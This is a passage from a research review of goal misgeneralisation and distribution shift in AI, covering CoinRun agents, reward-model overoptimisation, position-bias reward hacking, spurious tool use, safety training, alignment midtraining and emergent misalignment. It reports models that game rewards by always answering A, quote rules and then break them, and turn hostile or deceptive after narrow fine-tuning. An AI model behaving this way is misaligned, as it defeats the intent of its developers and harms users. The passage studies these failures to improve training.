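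The adversarial methods generally needed fewer training levels that distinguished the goals. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels did so, and some worked with a smaller share. The strongest method stored levels with high regret, edited them to make similar ones, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When no training level distinguished the goals, it succeeded only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

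The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside such games, so a more practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has achieved in the level so far during training. This worked badly in the chest game. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary underrated the levels that mattered. With this estimator, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

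Earlier researchers had developed these adversarial methods to make training more efficient and to improve competence in new environments. The results are thus evidence that methods can transfer between the fields, at least in small grid worlds. The adversary finds the rare situations itself, whereas group DRO needs labels for them. But the rewards in those situations must be correct. The paper assumes they are, though it acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

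### When the proxy and the goal never come apart

In the original CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls this a complete spurious correlation, in which a spurious rule agrees with the correct one on every training example. Colored MNIST was easier in this respect, because colour sometimes predicted the wrong label in training.

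Invariance methods cannot resolve a complete correlation. Suppose two rules f and g give the same output for every training example in every environment. Their losses are then equal in each environment:

Rₑ(f) = Rₑ(g) for every training environment e.

Both rules therefore have the same average loss and the same variance of losses, which V-REx penalises. IRM's practical penalty is also the same, because it depends only on the model's outputs and the labels. Group DRO does not favour either rule, because the groups in which the rules disagree are empty. Adding more environments does not help if the coin is at the end of the level in all of them. Which rule the agent learns then depends only on chance and inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariance methods might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but this can only work if the correlation varies between training environments.

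Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested classifiers on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. In the test, the digit and vehicle varied independently, and only the vehicle determined the label. ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) similarly reports that earlier methods could not improve on ERM when the correlation was complete.

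Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, learns several rules and uses a person's labels to choose between them. It trains one network with two or more output heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, and the method makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. It aims for independence rather than just disagreement because one head could reverse the other's answers while using the same feature. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head has learned to recognise the animal and the other the background, the method can choose between them using a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert.

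"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on a version of Waterbirds whose training set excludes every bird with a mismatched background, so bird type and background are completely correlated. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, using 16 labels from the new setting. An ordinary pair of independently trained models reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. DivDis did worse than Just Train Twice on the original CelebA data, where the correlation is incomplete. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice when group labels were available for tuning.

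Armstrong and colleagues applied the same general idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm, ACE. Their agent trained on ordinary levels and then explored 50 levels with moved coins, recording images without receiving rewards. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two reached the coin in 65.4% of test levels. In a second version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the right one. After a little more training on the chosen reward function, this agent reached the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent.

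The script that always moved right scored 55.5%, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent, 65.4% for the prudent agent, and 71.7% for the agent whose reward function a person had picked. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved, but the result covers one game, and the company that owns the algorithm ran the test. They give no score for an agent trained with correct rewards on the moved coins, so it is unclear how close 71.7% is to the best achievable score. DivDis and ACE both need unlabelled examples that distinguish the goals, which developers may not have if the relevant situation has yet to occur.

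### Detecting an unfamiliar level and asking for help

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with moved coins. At each step, the first agent calculated a score for its uncertainty or for how unusual the situation was. If the score crossed a threshold, the mentor chose the next action.

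The agent always did better with help than alone, but it asked at poor times when the decision to ask was based on its uncertainty about its next action. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what training data look like and gives high scores to data that differ. This did somewhat better, especially when the detector examined the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked at random, equally often, did about as well as the anomaly detectors and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty.

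Plaut, a co-author, reports that a simple time-based rule also outperformed sophisticated OOD detectors in CoinRun and the maze game. Under this rule, the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for a while without solving it. The experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggest that the detectors did worse because the moved coin covers very few pixels, while backgrounds and monsters cover many more and vary from level to level. The agent also has no reason to be uncertain when it sees the coin, because "move right" still prescribes a clear action.

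The agent's internal features seem to omit the coin. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training two policies directly on the test levels, solely to decide when the mentor should act. The policy that received the raw image handed control to the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's internal features did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where coins often lay. Both policies did far better than the detectors, so good timing was possible, but a detector that relies on the agent's features cannot react to something those features leave out.

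The time rule doesn't need to recognise the coin. It probably works because successful training runs ended at the coin, so an unusually long run suggests that the agent has not achieved what earned it rewards. However, the rule needs a task that visibly ends on success, and it reacts only after the agent has gone wrong. In CoinRun the mentor can lead the agent back to the coin, but a coffee robot that asks for help after a long delay may already have broken the vase. The theoretical guarantees for asking for help avoid this problem by assuming a measure of distance that reflects the changes that matter, which the detectors here did not have.

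### Letting a language model agent quit

A language model agent that operates software usually has no obvious mentor, so *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a simpler cautious action, quitting the task. The ordinary prompt describes the tools and tells the agent to respond at each step with either another action or a final answer. Agents with this prompt tended to carry on even when there was danger. When the prompt also said that the agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out negative consequences, the average safety score rose by 0.4 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 3.

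The effect is large for a few extra sentences, which developers can add to any agent's prompt without retraining. However, the method relies on the model recognising the risk. The CoinRun agent showed little uncertainty as it ran past the coin, and a language model that misunderstood its task with equal confidence might not quit. The experiment also did not start with agents known to have learned a wrong goal, so its result is about caution in general more than goal misgeneralisation.

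### How training history shapes the goal

Most of these experiments train an agent once, on one kind of task, but current AI systems go through several stages of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how earlier stages affect the goals that agents pursue later. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They gave 96 of these agents a second stage of training, which rewarded reaching an object that was usually different from the first. They tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

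Training had never required the agents to choose between two such objects, but they had fairly consistent preferences, including over objects they had never seen in training. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

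The objects' shape usually influenced these preferences more than their colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent relies on therefore seems to depend on details such as the particular shapes and colours, so it would be unsafe to assume that networks generally favour one kind of feature.

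The agents often kept preferences from the first training stage after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as redness, the agents came to value it more and valued the second goal's new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. If a developer discovers a proxy goal and adds correct training later, the proxy might therefore still have some influence. The maze experiments do not show how strong this effect would be in a large system.

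Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It represents the agent by a few variables and simulates how training would change them. They report that the model predicts accurately and extends to kinds of training history it was not fitted to. Such a model could help developers decide what to test, but only if they can list the relevant features. That is much easier for coloured shapes than for the goals of a language model.

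### How strong the evidence is

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be weak, unlike the strong evidence that systems exploit flaws in their stated objectives. All the examples of goal misgeneralisation she found came from demonstrations, and none had caused real-world harm. Some relied on crude differences between training and test, such as cheese that was always in one corner during training. She also argued that the examples show only how a system behaves, because nobody can observe what goal, if any, it has learned.

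Later experiments address some of this. In the minimax regret study, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour even when a small share of training levels distinguished the goals. Brown and Young's agents made consistent choices across hundreds of pairs of objects, which is better evidence of something like a goal than one repeated mistake would be. The work on asking for help gives some evidence about the inside of a network. It shows that the agent's features left out the coin, but it doesn't show that they contained a different goal. All three studies used small game environments, so Hadshar's point about realistic settings still applies.

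Hadshar suggests that the question of internal goals may matter less than it seems. If a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations. This view is close to the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use.

She also argues that a wrong goal often makes a system visibly incompetent. For example, a classifier that has learned to treat rulers in medical photographs as a sign of cancer will fail on more varied photographs. Developers are unlikely to release a system with such faults, but they can notice a fault only if their tests include cases that reveal it. In the corner game, agents trained in the ordinary way still misgeneralised when 1% of their training levels distinguished the goals. A test of 100 levels from the same mixture would contain, on average, one level in which the cheese was not in its usual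 place.

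## Experiments on language models: reward models and safety training

In the coin game, the researchers wrote the reward themselves and knew it was correct. Developers of language models often rely on a reward model instead, so a distribution shift can cause errors in the reward model as well as the language model. The reward model may misjudge unfamiliar answers, and even when the reward is right, the language model may learn the wrong rule from it.

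### How optimisation causes a shift

A reward model r gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An answer that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy and written π, to maximise

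average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the same language model before this stage of training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that the KL penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for the reward model's scores to remain relevant.

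The penalty is needed because a reward model with a low average error can still be very wrong about rare answers. Suppose its average error on the reference model's answers is ε. An answer that the reference model gives with probability p contributes p times its error to that average, so its error can be as large as ε/p. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and p is smaller than ε, the average places no limit on that answer's error. Training the policy then raises the probability of whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake, so the policy can have high regret under the true reward even when the reward model's average error is low.

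For example, suppose the reference model pads one answer in 1,000. Ordinary answers have a true quality of 0.8 and padded ones 0.2. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but gives padded ones 1.0, so its average error is only 0.0008. With no penalty, the best policy under the learned reward always writes padded answers, and its regret is 0.6. With a penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), which gives the following results.

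| Strength of the penalty, β | Padded answers | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement. Most of the damage occurs between β = 0.05 and β = 0.02. We can see this because we know the true quality of every answer, which developers do not. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find such a breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that its developers should therefore accept a limit on optimisation. They also consider severe failure the plausible default under strong optimisation. The example does not support that stronger claim, because a different pattern of errors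 could do little harm.

This kind of shift is harder to handle than a move to a new hospital, because training a policy favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas a hospital's patients do not change in response to a classifier's mistakes. Retraining the reward model on people's comparisons of answers from the updated policy would supply labels from the new distribution, but the next round of policy training would shift the distribution again.

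### Length, format and flattery as shortcuts

Some reward model errors follow a pattern, such as high scores for long or flattering answers. Ye and colleagues treat this as the same problem as an image classifier relying on backgrounds. They note that preference data usually lack the environment or group labels that IRM and Group DRO need.

Their method, PRISM, calculates the attributes instead. Simple rules measure an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. PRISM then minimises

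−log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

averaged over the training pairs. Δr is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar surface attributes and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it makes training demand a larger lead where surface attributes cannot explain the person's choice. R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each attribute across a batch of answers. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the first change is mild: a pair whose answers have equal scores gets at most about 5% more weight than in ordinary training.

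PRISM's theory is a form of invariance, in which lengthening an answer or changing its tone should leave the reward unchanged. Unlike IRM, it does not need several environments, but someone has to list the transformations. The correlation penalty resembles the fairness condition of independence and has the same weakness. If better answers really are longer on average, even a perfect reward model's scores will correlate with length, and the penalty will apply to them. GPT-4o's scores also covered helpfulness, and penalizing a reward model for rewarding helpfulness would seem to defeat its purpose.

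PRISM improved accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which the reward model must prefer the better of two answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% after ordinary training. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions (86.4% to 93.1%) and safety questions (87.8% to 91.1%). The best competing method with the same base model scored 87.0%. On another test, RM-Bench, the ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, while PRISM's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero. PRISM had the best average on that test, 71.0%, but it scored only 46.9% on the hardest questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the twelve alternatives did better on those questions.

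Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of training pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. They use fixed rules to edit the preferred answer's format, wording or tone while trying to preserve its content. During training, they measure how much each edit changes the answer's lead over the rejected one. The pair's weight is

max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If an answer leads by 1.2 points with its bullet points and by 0.5 without them, s is 0.7 and the pair's weight falls to 0.3. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whereas DynaCF gives less weight to examples that the model may be getting right for a bad reason.

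| Reward model | RM-Bench, all questions: ordinary / DynaCF | RM-Bench, hardest: ordinary / DynaCF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 69.0% / 73.1% | 41.3% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 72.2% / 74.2% | 49.8% / 54.4% |

On the hardest questions, the smaller model improved by 8.7 points but only reached chance accuracy. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights just once, before training, the smaller model scored 66.4% overall, worse than with ordinary training. At that stage it had not yet learned which shortcuts to rely on, so its sensitivity to an edit did not reliably predict what it would learn later. Recalculating the weights throughout training produced the gains in the table.

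Both methods borrow ideas from shift research and bring modest improvements at 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of this evidence comes from fixed sets of answers, so it does not show what happens when optimising a policy leads it to answers that the reward model scores wrongly. DynaCF's tests cover only the reward model, but Ye and colleagues used theirs to improve a 9-billion-parameter language model, which then won more comparisons against GPT-4 than it did when improved with the rival reward models they tested. In one version, the language model wrote eight answers and kept the one with the highest score. This is weak optimisation, because an answer that a model writes once in 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of appearing among eight. The test would therefore rarely expose an error like the one in the worked example.

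### A correct reward that fits two rules

Even a perfect reward model would not determine which rule a language model learns. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language version of the coin game. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They trained ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the options shuffled.

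Many of the models learned to choose A. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 82% of the time after training on shuffled options, but only 31% of the time after training with the correct answer in a fixed position, and it then chose A for 94% of questions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone does not protect a model, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still learned it.

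Some models could still solve the problems. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model judged the written reasoning. By its judgement, the first model reached the correct solution but chose a wrong option on 66% of test questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%, so the exact frequency is uncertain. Under both checks, a loss of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the low score. This fits the behavioural idea of goal misgeneralisation better than a classifier's mistake does, although "choose A" barely counts as a goal.

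The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was following position rather than a preference for violence. After 200 further training steps on shuffled maths questions, it still chose the violent option 70% of the time when it came first. That result comes from a single prompt, but the same model also kept choosing A on general-knowledge questions after retraining, although some other models recovered much better.

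Mishra and colleagues' remedy was more varied data, as in CoinRun. They did not test a method from shift research, and the standard methods could not have helped, because the shortcut gave the correct answer in every training example. The uneven recovery suggests that developers should vary the data before a model learns a shortcut, since later correction may not remove it.

### Tools used for the wrong reason

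The same problem can affect an agent's decisions without lowering its score much. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from code. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, such as a line resembling a web-index reference on the factual questions. Then they asked new maths questions with and without the cue and compared how often the agent searched.

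On a set of school maths problems, the web-index cue raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4% without the cue and 83.0% with it, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Rewarding the final answer does little to discourage this habit, and a test that checks only final answers would miss it. In a deployed agent, each unnecessary search would take time and cost money, and could send information outside the system.

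Code-like cues attached to the maths problems, however, caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it can use that tool well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths barely changed. The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put code-like cues on the factual questions, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

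If this explanation is right, an agent could learn more shortcuts as it becomes more capable. The evidence is limited to one model trained for 30 steps, with one run per condition. In another comparison, the shortcut was clear when at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, and it largely disappeared at 70%. With so few runs, it is uncertain where that threshold lies.

Yang and colleagues take their formal framework from Group DRO. They define reliance on a shortcut as the gap between the worst group's risk and the average risk, then extend the idea from final answers to the choice of tool. They did not train an agent with Group DRO. Instead, they deducted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. This reduced searches on maths problems to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, without reducing accuracy. The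 result is strong, but it comes from directly supervising the decision to use a tool. An agent that had learned never to search would do just as well on maths problems.

### Safety training on unfamiliar requests

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. The training examples cannot cover every such request, so developers rely on the refusals generalising to new ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, studied how the order of the examples affects this generalisation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from versions whose built-in safety training had been removed.

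The researchers first had the untrained model answer each prompt and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe example paired with that prompt. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe example. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and divided them into three stages. Within each stage, training began with the easier pairs and gradually added harder ones. At the end of a stage, the trained model became the reference model for the next.

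On three sets of harmful requests from other sources, models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time on average. The staged method reduced this to 9.9%, while general ability changed little and the models almost never refused harmless requests. A simpler curriculum without the stages reduced the rate by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the staged method, so much of the improvement probably came from introducing harder examples gradually.

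Kumar and colleagues also measured the shift between their training and test prompts, which many studies of safety training describe only vaguely. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, as researchers do in practice to estimate the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt, was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three test sets. For two samples of the training data it was 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The inputs had clearly changed, although a classifier can succeed by using differences in style that have no bearing on safety.

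The mix of harms also differed between the training and test sets. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training set and 39% of the test set.

| Kinds of harm | Harmful answers, ordinary DPO | Harmful answers, staged method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% | 22.2 points |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.1 points |

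Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain was largest where training coverage was thinnest. That is true in percentage points, but the method removed about the same proportion of harmful answers in both rows, roughly three quarters. The improvement did carry over to unfamiliar categories, though the method may have improved safety in general without being especially good at handling them. The training method came from curriculum learning, a separate line of work on the order of training examples, and shift research contributed only the measurement.

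In a further experiment on one model family, the benefit grew with model size, mainly because ordinary DPO did worse on the larger models. The benefit was 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Kumar and colleagues ran this comparison once per size and did not test any model above 9 billion parameters.

Other evidence suggests that usefulness carries over more easily than safety does. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four commercial models on requests put into a new form with the same meaning. After adapting to the new form, most of the models with reported results lost far more safety than usefulness. The researchers did not test a remedy from shift research. Their results are consistent with the argument in *Why Does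 Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that doing a task safely can be harder to learn than doing the task.

### Teaching principles before behaviour

Developers could try to influence which rule a model learns by first teaching it the reasons behind the desired behaviour. In alignment midtraining, they continue pretraining the model on documents that describe its intended principles or character, then train it on examples of conversations and tasks. If those examples fit several motives, the documents should make the model more likely to learn the intended one. This is an attempt to change the model's inductive biases. It addresses the same ambiguity in the data as research on distribution shift, though it does not come from that research.

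In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might be motivated either to choose the cheapest crew or to follow a charter, which never mentions cost. The charter requires a crew to have enough skill for the voyage and fewer than three completed runs that week, and gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work that year. Because the world is fictional, the models could not have learned its rules beforehand.

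Their largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then received the same general training in following instructions. Finally, each learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. The test used new cases in which the two goals led to different choices.

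With only these ambiguous examples, both copies mostly followed the motive from their midtraining documents, as intended. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive.

| Motive in the midtraining documents | Task examples | Test choices that followed the midtrained motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
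| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The size of the effect is less surprising given how well each rule fits the task examples. In the second row, a model that always chooses the cheapest crew gets every example right, while one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong. The other 8,028 examples favour neither rule. A few examples that distinguish two rules can also have a large influence when they favour the right one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels had a similarly large but helpful effect, because those levels rewarded the intended goal.

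Real training data could easily contain 2% conflicting examples. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to check two widely used safety datasets, and it classified 82% of the preferred answers in one of them as unsafe. That dataset marks the safer of two answers, and both are often harmful. Developers who use such data without checking it may be teaching their models the opposite of what they intend.

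The conflicting examples also made the clerk more sensitive to price. In the main test, the crew selected under the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest. When Baines and colleagues varied this ratio, a model trained only on ambiguous examples kept following the charter as the extra cost rose. A model also trained on the 2% of conflicting examples followed it much less often at higher prices. Yet the two models endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the difference.

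The result also held for smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and for midtraining on anywhere from millions of tokens to a billion. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect from midtraining at any amount tested. Changing the task examples altered behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining. When Baines and colleagues included 10% of examples for each motive, with the remaining 80% ambiguous, both midtrained motives weakened.

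A second experiment tested whether a model that learns some rules from examples also follows others it has only read about. This is close to the question about unseen requirements that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open. The midtraining documents included all seven of the charter's clauses, but the task examples required only five. Models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining on the charter. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

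These are real gains, but a clerk that follows a rule about half the time is not reliable. Some of the benefit came from examples within the documents. Baines and colleagues removed the stories that showed clerks applying the two clauses and used general descriptions of such clerks instead, and the gain shrank in both models. This weakens the main argument for midtraining, that it could teach behaviour developers cannot demonstrate.

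They found a similar problem with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Models were first trained on text describing eight rules, then trained to use four of them. Their use of the other four fell during the second stage, at every model size tested.

The effect of midtraining on the charter also depended on how the model was trained afterwards. In a 26-billion-parameter model, it raised rule-following by 34% when followed by training on worked examples, but only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The maths models that solved a problem and still answered A behaved similarly.

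Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most conditions only once, that their clerk's task is simple, and that AI companies may have better versions of the method. They also cite mixed results from those companies. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about its model's principles improved behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. A team at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model later learned to reason. Midtraining therefore seems useful when later training examples are consistent with it, but developers cannot rely on it to make up for examples that are missing or wrong.

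### Broad generalisation in the wrong direction

Although good behaviour spread less widely than developers would want in most of these experiments, bad behaviour can spread too widely. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow subject may start to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the original study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports that those models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, without any prompt designed to defeat their safety training.

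This is generalisation in the technical sense, because the model applies something it learned in one setting to many others. The insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and ordinary training data from the same narrow subject cannot distinguish them. But the case falls outside the strict definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the training signal rewards harmful output. A method that made models extend their training more consistently could make this problem worse.

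Gulati and Raval reproduced the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts both text and images. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another language model rate how harmful its answers were, from 0 to 100. They kept only the worst of three answers to each question, so the scores are higher than they would be for the answers a typical user would see. On general questions about images, the average score rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 after. The score also rose sharply when only 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

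The fine-tuned model scored lower, at 41.2, on questions without images. Another version, fine-tuned by changing fewer parameters, scored only 1.2 on these questions, although it gave clearly harmful answers to questions with images. A developer who tested this version only on text would have concluded that it was safe. The bad behaviour had spread beyond questions about faces but remained partly tied to the kind of input used in training.

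Gulati and Raval also looked for a simple internal cause of the harmful behaviour, and found that ten directions captured 60 to 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations. They concluded that the behaviour occupies a small part of the model's internal space. But they did not subtract the original model's activations, so some of this structure may be unrelated to the harm.

Two remedies made the answers much less harmful, but neither removed the behaviour completely. The more effective one was further fine-tuning on harmless answers in a narrow subject. The other shifted the model's activations away from the harmful directions while it generated text. Neither is a standard method from shift research.

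## Stress tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers can test it on inputs that differ from the training data in a way chosen to expose a particular failure. Both fields rely on these stress tests. They are more complicated for safety evaluators because the software around the model may change between testing and use, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Identical training, different models

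D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why an ordinary test set is not enough. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Ordinary test scores don't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

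The coin game was underspecified in this sense, but the cow classifier was not, because its training data favoured the background and every run of ERM would have learned to use it. D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by training a model several times with different random seeds and comparing the copies on a stress test. If all the copies get worse by a similar amount, the training data may have favoured a bad rule. If their results vary widely, the data did not determine which rule the model would learn. The method can miss underspecification, because a strong inductive bias may lead every copy to the same wrong rule.

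One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting values. The copies' accuracy, measured by AUC, varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. The same risk score could therefore mean different things depending on which copy a clinic received. Clinics with few doctors, where the system would be most useful, may well use cameras that were not in the training data.

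The language example uses Google's 2018 model BERT. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two similarity scores measures how strongly a model associates a profession with one gender. The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Models that did better on the ordinary test were only slightly more likely to have a strong gender association, so a developer could choose a model with a weak one while losing little or no accuracy.

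The same three designs appear in the safety experiments described above.

| Kind of stress test | What the tester does | Example from D'Amour and colleagues | Counterpart in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compares results across subgroups | Accuracy on skin conditions for each skin type | Harmful answers for each category of harm |
| Shifted | Draws inputs from a changed distribution | Retina images from an unfamiliar camera | CoinRun levels with the coin moved |
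| Contrastive | Changes one feature of an input and compares the outputs | Replacing "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman" | Raising the cost of following the clerk's charter in the midtraining study |

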